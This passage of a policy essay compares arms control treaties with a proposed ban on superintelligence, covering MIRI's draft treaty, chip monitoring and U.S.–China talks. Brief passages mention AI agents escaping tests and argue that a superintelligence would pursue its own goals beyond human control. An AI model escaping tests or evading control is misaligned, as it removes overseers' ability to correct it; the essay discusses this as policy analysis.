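The three signatories never tested in the atmosphere again, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. The ban held despite these two nuclear-armed holdouts, whereas McGinnis thought that holdouts would defeat a ban on AI. The superpowers lost little by complying, because they could learn most of what they wanted from underground tests. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can give up a dangerous way of competing when they have another way to compete.

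A later treaty shows how hard it can be to enforce a limit rather than a complete ban. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. During the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada and made explosions look larger. Once both governments wanted to settle the question, they found a way to check that revealed little else. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty came into force two years later.

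A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. It has never come into force, but the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing by the time it was signed.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. This was Joy's model for relinquishing dangerous technologies. Nixon's government thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and might infect friendly troops. They were also cheap, so American research might show poorer countries how to build them. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. It therefore gave up little by destroying its own stocks, which it had done by 1973.

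The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective use. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation, a power Baruch had tried to take away.

The Soviet Union signed the convention, then expanded its biological weapons programme and kept it running for about twenty more years. Part of the programme operated through Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on the whole programme at its height.

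In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not send anyone to investigate. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's decision, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that visited the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the day of the accident.

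The best evidence about the programme came from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. American and British experts visited some civilian sites but never got into the main military laboratories.

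Alibek later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the Soviet government could not tell Nixon's real renunciation from a false one. Even in an assurance game, a promise nobody can check may not create enough trust for the other side to hold back.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Daley cites disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and adds that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector therefore needs to look closely to tell which, and may learn valuable secrets in the process. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory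 Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the convention still lacks effective verification.

Yet few states are known to have broken the convention, which nearly 190 have joined. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. The American government says that Russia and North Korea still have programmes, which both deny. There may be others, because without inspectors nobody can measure the ban's success. But the evidence does not suggest that most governments wanted these weapons and held back only because of the treaty. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, observes that even if AI makes such weapons easier to design, the reasons against using them will not change.

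The history counts against the claim that obeying a ban must leave a state behind in a way that matters. The United States fell far behind the Soviet Union in biological weapons, and the balance of power hardly changed, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A state that gave up superintelligence might have nothing to deter a rival that built it.

### Chemical weapons with inspectors

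*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) states that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors visit weapons sites and commercial chemical plants. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them under supervision. They declared about 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American. Russia destroyed its last declared weapons in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023.

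Chemical plants, like fermenters, have civilian uses, and their owners have trade secrets to protect. But chemical companies helped design the inspections and agreed to rules on what inspectors could see. Chemical weapons are also easier to find than biological ones, because an arsenal large enough to matter in a war takes tonnes of material, while a biological stock can be grown from a single vial.

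Inspectors have been less successful with small quantities. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2018, less than a year after Russia had destroyed its declared stock, a former spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain concluded that Russian agents were responsible, which Russia denies.

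The contrast suggests that inspections help, but other differences could also explain it. The chemical treaty came after the Cold War, when Russia and the United States had less reason to keep chemical weapons. Masks and protective suits had also made the weapons less useful. And nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), a series published by Uppsala University.

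### When such bans have held

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 comes closer than the test ban or the biological convention to showing what happens when rivals ban a weapon that both find useful. The United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Inspectors observed the destruction and kept watch outside missile factories for years. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

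| Treaty | Could others detect a violation? | What the rivals gave up | Whose compliance mattered | What a state could do on finding a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes, from abroad | Little, since they could test underground | Mainly the two superpowers | Resume its own tests within months |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Rarely, without an insider | Weapons that most armies did not want | Any state with skilled biologists | Rely on nuclear deterrence |
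| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | Yes, with inspectors | Useful missiles, though both kept others | The two superpowers | Deploy such missiles again |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Large stocks yes, small ones rarely | Weapons of limited use against protected troops | Any state with a chemical industry | Rely on protective equipment and other weapons |

In all four cases, the states that gave something up kept another way to fight or deter an attack. A ban on superintelligence would leave states with less capable AI, which might be enough for most military purposes. But if a superintelligence could defeat everything else, less capable AI would be a poor substitute, and a state that thought it could control a superintelligence would have far more to gain by cheating than states had under any of these treaties.

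The test ban worked even though France and China did not join, because their tests did not threaten the signatories much. A ban on biological weapons needs far more countries, since many have the skills to make such weapons. The number of countries needed for a ban on superintelligence depends on how many can build one. If only the United States and China can, an agreement between them would cover most of the danger for a time, although Daley notes that they would need help from other countries that host chips and data centres.

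Companies build most advanced AI, which complicates a ban between governments. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert material from civilian programmes to weapons, while treaties such as the one on medium-range missiles let rivals check one another's weapons. A ban on superintelligence would need both kinds, since a company's data centre could hide a government project, and a government might not know what a company was doing.

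The most important difference with AI may be how much time rivals have to respond to a violation. A secret nuclear test gave the tester some information, but new weapons took years to build and deploy. Even the Soviet biological programme, which stayed hidden for most of two decades, left its rivals able to defend themselves. Shulman and Armstrong feared that an intelligence explosion would leave no time to respond. In that case, evidence that emerged as slowly as it did about Biopreparat would come far too late. Being ready to resume testing reassured the American military in 1963, but being ready to resume AI development would be more dangerous. If two states each stayed a few weeks from building a superintelligence so that they could respond quickly to cheating, either could also cheat within weeks.

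### What these treaties mean for AI

Daley applies this history to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs and let each other monitor them. He assumes that both would go on developing AI and would agree only to give warning. This is a much weaker bargain than a ban, but he thinks that it would run into three problems from the history of arms control:

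- Access that shows whether a state is complying can also expose its secrets. Daley takes this from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. To check a training run, a monitor might learn how fast a country can gather computing power and how its best laboratory works.
- Better monitoring can also mean better spying. AI that helps to find forbidden training runs can extract more from the same records, and a state has to consider what its rival may learn from stored data in the future.
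- What counts as adequate verification is a political choice. Opponents of a treaty can present any imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it, as critics of the test ban did.

Fear of spying can lead a state to release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better instruments can also increase this fear, and so make an agreement harder to reach.

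The test-ban talks followed this pattern, but the later treaties show that governments can avoid it. Inspectors of the missile treaty had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile with an identical first stage. They used radiation detectors that read the missiles' neutron signatures, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). This showed them which missile was present, the only thing they were entitled to ask. Daley wants AI monitoring to work in a similar way. He proposes that each side test what the monitoring equipment reveals beyond compliance, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and let the inspected state check how inspectors handled it. He accepts that some secrets would still leak and that nobody has shown that such a system would work against a hostile state.

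Help Net Security stresses that AI models differ from missiles because a model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order. This is a serious problem for rules about how AI systems must behave, but less so for a ban on building such systems, because large training runs need chips and power that outsiders may be able to trace.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that arms control is the wrong model altogether because AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over chips, factories, skilled people and energy rather than a number of weapons that inspectors could count. This is a good argument against treating all AI as a weapon, but nuclear technology also produces electricity, and inspectors still track the material that could go into bombs. The comparison depends on whether superintelligence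 needs an ingredient that inspectors could trace as easily.

Even a good technical method of verification would not make governments want an agreement. Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. Daley adds that a state confident of winning a lasting lead has no reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. Baruch's plan had a similar weakness, since it would have required the Soviet Union to accept controls while only the United States had atomic bombs.

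This favours negotiating before anyone has a superintelligence. Shaw and colleagues call for "anticipatory arms control", which means agreeing on restraint before a technology takes a military form or becomes too widespread to limit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent. It banned nuclear weapons from orbit before either superpower had based its defence on them, so neither had to give up an advantage it already held.

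In April 2026, more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies met in Pacific Grove, California, to begin such a process for AI that affects nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers later published seven voluntary principles, including human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of them limits how capable an AI system may become. Shaw and colleagues admit that many companies do not yet see these dangers as their responsibility. Governments were doing little better. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February. In May, negotiators at the main conference on nuclear proliferation removed every mention of AI from its draft conclusions, and the conference then ended without agreeing on any conclusions.

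Fallout gave people in the 1950s a reason to demand a test ban. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika published in Russian, Panda and Chris LaRoche argue that AI has not yet had a comparable moment. They doubt that incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents from tests will create lasting political pressure, because they are remote from most people's lives and have caused little harm so far.

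Technical work can begin before that pressure exists. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban, and the 1996 treaty used much of their work. Daley doubts that there is that much time for AI. He proposes short rounds of joint tests, in which companies, chip makers and government agencies would find out how quickly monitoring can detect a forbidden training run. If monitoring detects the run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the other state would learn of the violation too late to prevent it.

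## A draft treaty against superintelligence

In October 2025, scientists and public figures asked governments for the kind of ban that McGinnis and Vinge had thought would fail. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories include the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks.

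The statement leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus and how to measure public support. Stuart Russell, who also signed, wrote that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. For now, such a requirement would amount to a ban, as would Tegmark's proposal to require safety bounds.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions and religious groups have endorsed, repeats the demand. Other appeals are more limited. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in October 2026 who want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents. This body would regulate AI development without prohibiting it.

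The statement was too short to show whether a ban could be enforced. A month after it appeared, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty.

### The terms

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. The draft therefore limits the size of training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the computers perform.

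| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and the developer may use only methods on an official list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, apart from exemptions for safe uses such as self-driving vehicles |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that existed before the treaty | Illegal |

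These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose low limits partly because algorithms improve, so a training run of a given size produces a more capable model each year. They describe all their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

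The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries might later join, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would run the inspections, and its director could tighten a limit for 30 days in an emergency without asking the council first. The drafters give these two countries the leading role because they have most of the advanced AI projects, but a deal between them alone would not last. The drafters estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

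Other states would therefore need a reason to join. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while non-members normally could not buy chips or the machines that make them. If a state still tried to build a superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

### Counting chips

McGinnis argued that nobody could check a ban on AI research, but the draft relies on controlling AI chips, which inspectors may be able to trace. Nvidia designs the great majority of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors at a few factories could follow most new chips to their destinations. China's growing chip industry would need its own inspectors.

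Chips already in use are harder to trace. Each member would have 120 days to declare every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14. Sixteen chips then manage 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second:

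10^22 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days and two years because they assume that chips use less precise arithmetic, which doubles their speed, and spend slightly less time waiting. On either estimate, a small undeclared group could reach the size at which monitoring begins, but would take years to reach the size that the treaty forbids.

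The same calculation shows what larger hidden groups could do. The last column gives how hard the drafters think each group would be to find.

| H100s working together | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | Perhaps quite difficult |

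Inspectors could therefore expect to find the data centres that companies use for their largest models, but a state that hid a few hundred chips could break the limit within a year. It would gain little at first, because with the algorithms of 2025 a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model weaker than ones anybody can download. So few chips would become dangerous only if algorithms improved.

Someone could also split the chips among many buildings. For about $50 million, a hundred buildings with 16 chips each would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they worked together as efficiently as one data centre. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for the usual training methods, but researchers are working on methods that need less communication. The draft counts linked chips as one group wherever they are, and forbids research that would make it easier to train a superintelligence outside monitored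 sites.

Inspectors would also need to know what declared chips were doing, since the treaty lets people run existing models. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let people run models. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Chips could eventually report their own activity, but Scher and colleagues think that secure versions of this technology are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the sites or check that the chips were off.

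### Why the treaty restricts research

Better algorithms would gradually undermine any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024, that the training needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, the number of years before 10^24 FLOP achieves what takes 10^26 today is:

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2

If algorithms improved 6 times a year, it would take about 2.6 years. Smaller runs would follow:

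| Size of run that matches 10^26 FLOP today | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the legal limit | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a year's work for 16 H100s | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

Sudden advances could reduce the computation needed for training even faster. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about 7 on its own. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

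They therefore want to restrict the research itself, though they call this "normally a bad idea". The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and training methods designed to avoid monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue. The two kinds of research would be hard to separate because the same technique can serve both. For example, FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the main calculations in a transformer, can speed up both a medical model and a general-purpose chatbot.

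Limits on chips would slow some of this research anyway, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), one of the drafters, listed 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and in Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and worked out how much computing the original experiments used. A limit of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. At the speed assumed above, one H100 could repeat all their training in about 28 hours.

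Barnett probably undercounted the computing that inventors used, because published papers leave out failed experiments. But the inventors had little reason to economise and might have managed with less. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s, and a project of that size would be easier to find. However, the trend doesn't show that good ideas now require more chips, since it may partly reflect researchers having more of them available.

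### Looking for forbidden research

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says he knows of no way to find every group of 8 H100s in the world. He lists 28 methods that inspectors could use to gather other evidence.

| What the methods deal with | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, searches at short notice, sting operations |
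| Known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated checks of computer code, review of papers before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for unfamiliar training methods, scans of what people use models for |
| The spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from spreading |

Five of the 28, such as having national leaders publicly condemn secret projects, are not verification in the ordinary sense. Some would also need years of development. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could copy this and also offer asylum to informants and their families.

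Informants can expose a secret programme, but sometimes only after many years. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme after it had run for most of two decades with tens of thousands of staff. A secret AI project might employ far fewer people, though it would also have fewer qualified people to recruit. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI, few enough for governments to keep track of.

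Monitoring data centres would provide another check. A group could test its ideas on a few hidden chips, but to train a large model it would probably want to use a declared data centre, where inspectors would look for methods they didn't recognise. This check would fail if the group also had a large secret data centre, which is why Scher considers large secret ones the hardest problem.

The research ban could gain many years even if inspectors missed many violations. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a reduction to 10 per cent would stretch the 4.2 years in the example above to 42. This is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas first, so progress would fall by less than effort.

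AI systems that do research could undo this gain. They need no salary, can't be imprisoned and rarely report their owners. Once they can do most AI research, a secret project will need chips but few human experts, so interviews and whistleblowers won't be much help. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, AI agents already found better methods than human researchers on several narrow problems with clear tests. Scher therefore wants to stop such systems from spreading before governments have to police how people use them.

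### McGinnis's garage

McGinnis's claim that AI research can be done in a garage is still true of much research into algorithms, but not of training the most capable models. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) presents the company's model as unusually cheap, yet training it took 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that complied with American export rules at the time. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would have taken about 20 years in a garage with 16 of those chips. A comparable model in the Llama family took 30.84 million hours on faster chips, or 220 years with 16 of them.

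Scher cites reports from the industry that many methods succeed in small experiments but fail in large ones, and other research has found that some important innovations give different benefits at different scales. A secret group without large data centres could therefore make many discoveries without knowing which would help at larger scales.

To enforce a ban, a government doesn't have to watch all AI research, which McGinnis was right to say it can't do. It has to stop people from combining new ideas with enough computing power to use them. The estimates above suggest that chip limits alone could do this for a few years, and for longer if the research ban slows progress. After that, his premise could become true again, because someone might be able to train a dangerous model in a garage.

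### Sabotage and export controls

In Superintelligence Strategy (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states restrain their rivals by the threat of sabotage instead of by treaty. They argue that any major power would disrupt a rival's AI project before it produced a decisive advantage, first with spying and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by trying to get far ahead. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

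The plan doesn't require trust or a signed agreement, and the threat is fairly credible, because a state that expected to lose the race would have a strong reason to act. But critics doubt that states could tell when a rival was close to a superintelligence, agree on what justified an attack, or carry one out without starting a war. Nuclear deterrence is simpler, since everyone can recognise a nuclear attack and no defence can stop a large one. A state can spread its data centres over many sites or put them underground, and an attack on the buildings would leave the algorithms intact. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more resources into its nuclear weapons programme and hid it better.

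The invented example of two states deciding whether to build a superintelligence shows another weakness, which is that a milder punishment deters secret building only if states have much better intelligence about their rivals. A state that built one alone, at a 2 per cent risk of disaster, could expect to gain 7.8. When discovery led to a full race, worth −32, a 20 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter it. If discovery leads only to the loss of a data centre worth 5, secret building is worth 7.8(1 − d) − 5d, where d is the chance that rivals find the project and destroy it in time. This is negative only when d exceeds 61 per cent.

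Scher and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to deter violations of the treaty. They want chips kept in a small number of known places partly so that members could disable them. The treaty would supplement this threat with an agreed limit, inspections to show who had crossed it, and a procedure for settling disputes before anyone attacked.

A different plan is for the United States to stay ahead and deny its rivals chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar in a 2024 essay, with a coalition of democracies in the lead. The leader could then use some of its advantage to work on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is least dangerous when the leader does this.

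*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from DeepSeek-V3 that export controls can't completely stop the countries they target from coming close to the frontier. But DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem is bans on advanced chips and has never been money, so the controls clearly hamper it. Barnett thinks that rival states already have enough chips for the kind of algorithmic research his study covers. Export controls should therefore limit the size of a rival's models more than its algorithmic progress.

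A six-month lead is also useful only if six months is enough time to make a superintelligence safe. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that export controls fall far short because a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and no known technique would keep it under human control. If that is right, it matters little which country builds one.

### Objections to the ban itself

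Someone could think the treaty is workable and still oppose it. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up valuable technology, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They still prefer it to a race they believe may kill everyone.

A government that can inspect every large computer and question researchers about their work could use those powers against its opponents. Scher warns that some of his methods could be used to repress political opposition and suppress legitimate research. Two governments would also control the technical body, and the treaty might last for decades. The drafters reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence and could hold unrivalled power permanently.

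This reply depends on the superintelligence obeying its owners. The main argument for the treaty is that a superintelligence probably won't obey them, in which case nobody ends up in command. The two dangers are alternatives, and either one is a reason to support the treaty. But someone who expects superintelligence to be both controllable and widely available has much less reason to support it, and would see the inspections mainly as a threat to freedom.

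The benefits lost to a ban depend on how long it lasts. Existing models would remain available, as would specialised AI for uses such as medicine, but general-purpose models would stop improving. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million deaths that it could have prevented. If, without a delay, it would also carry a 10 per cent risk of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, the level of risk that Scher and colleagues use in their argument, that risk would amount to an expected 820 million deaths. A delay that removed the risk entirely would then save lives on balance if it lasted less than about 27 years. The limit would be about 14 years if the delay removed only half the risk, and less than three years if it removed all of an initial risk of 1 per cent.

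The calculation is crude because it leaves out people born later, and counting them would greatly favour the ban. It also treats a cure for half of all deaths as certain. But it does show that a high risk justifies a very long ban only if the delay also makes the machine safer. Scher and colleagues expect to need a long halt because alignment seems hard and nobody can be sure when they have solved it. They would end the halt once alignment research had succeeded for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a monitored international project was ready to proceed cautiously.

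Others hope AI could do the alignment research during a much shorter pause. The drafters consider this a gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be safe to rely on. The experiments with automated researchers partly support their caution, since those agents worked only on problems with clear tests.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that superintelligence needs a special policy. In AI as Normal Technology (2025), they argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They would rather make society more resilient, for example through better computer security, than restrict AI to a few approved organisations, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, did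 not sign the October 2026 letter about containment. He has argued that the escapes that year mostly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence.

Scher and colleagues agree that society manages most dangerous technologies by adapting to them. They doubt adaptation would work for AI, because some attacks take far fewer resources than defending against them, and because AI may find weaknesses before people can repair them. Whether they are right depends largely on whether AI improves gradually enough for people to adapt. If it does, a ban would give up great benefits for little extra safety.

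### How the drafters expect it might fail

Scher and colleagues believed their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025. They warned that delay would weaken it, because more chips would spread around the world, governments might build secret data centres, and companies would train models that were dangerous to run. The draft mainly controls training, because it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not clearly capable enough for such use to matter much. A treaty signed today would probably have to control the use of existing models too, which would require more intrusive inspections.

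The treaty also assumes that better AI will continue to need large amounts of computing during training. Since 2024, companies have improved their models considerably by letting them reason for longer when they answer, which shifts some of the computing from training to use. An entirely different approach that needs far fewer chips might emerge with little warning, and the draft's limits on computing would then be a poor guide to how capable a system is.

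Leaving the chips in place also creates the danger that a government that abandoned the treaty could seize its own data centres and start training immediately. At the speeds in the table above, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, which would leave other countries little time to respond. If members destroyed their chips and closed the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The drafters rejected this option because it would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI, and because the drafters were optimistic that inspections and a credible threat of enforcement would be enough.

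They say the two main threats to the treaty are countries that refuse to join and secret projects by governments that have joined. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of ending the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves, even if no secret project existed. In the earlier example with a 12 per cent risk of disaster, a state preferred to build once it was less than 83 per cent confident that its rival had stopped. A suspicion that inspectors could neither confirm nor rule out might therefore be enough to end the ban.

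## The United States and China on military AI and superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would need both the United States and China to take part, and neither government has offered to stop developing AI at any level of ability. They have discussed smaller limits, some for years. The oldest discussions are about weapons that choose their own targets. These talks are a harder test of whether rivals will give something up than the talks on biological weapons were, because many armies want autonomous weapons, while most had little use for biological ones.

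### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone activates it, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. The person who activated it may not know which target it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote operator selects the targets and decides whether to attack. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

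The laws of war already apply to such weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. States disagree about whether they also need a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have discussed the question in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

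Support for new rules on autonomous weapons has grown. In 2018 only 26 of 88 participants wanted a complete ban, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries that wanted a new law. By November 2026 about 100 favoured binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. These figures measure different demands, so they exaggerate the growth, but most governments now want some kind of agreement.

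The countries that make the most advanced weapons have resisted a ban. In 2018 Russia argued that existing law was enough, and the United States, Israel and Japan also declined to support one. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations in 2021. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, but few other countries supported it.

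The convention's members held a review conference in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. Delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some would not accept the word "negotiate".

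The experts now have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement that left the way to a treaty open, while the Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity. The conference went further than in 2021, when it gave the experts only ten days to consider "possible measures". But the result does not commit any country to give up a weapon, and the same countries can block the next step.

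Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as campaigners did for landmines and cluster munitions. Diplomats objected that such a treaty would be of little use if the countries developing the weapons stayed out, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). The landmine treaty gives this objection some support. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, began to leave because they feared a Russian attack and thought it too dangerous to keep a ban that Russia had never accepted.

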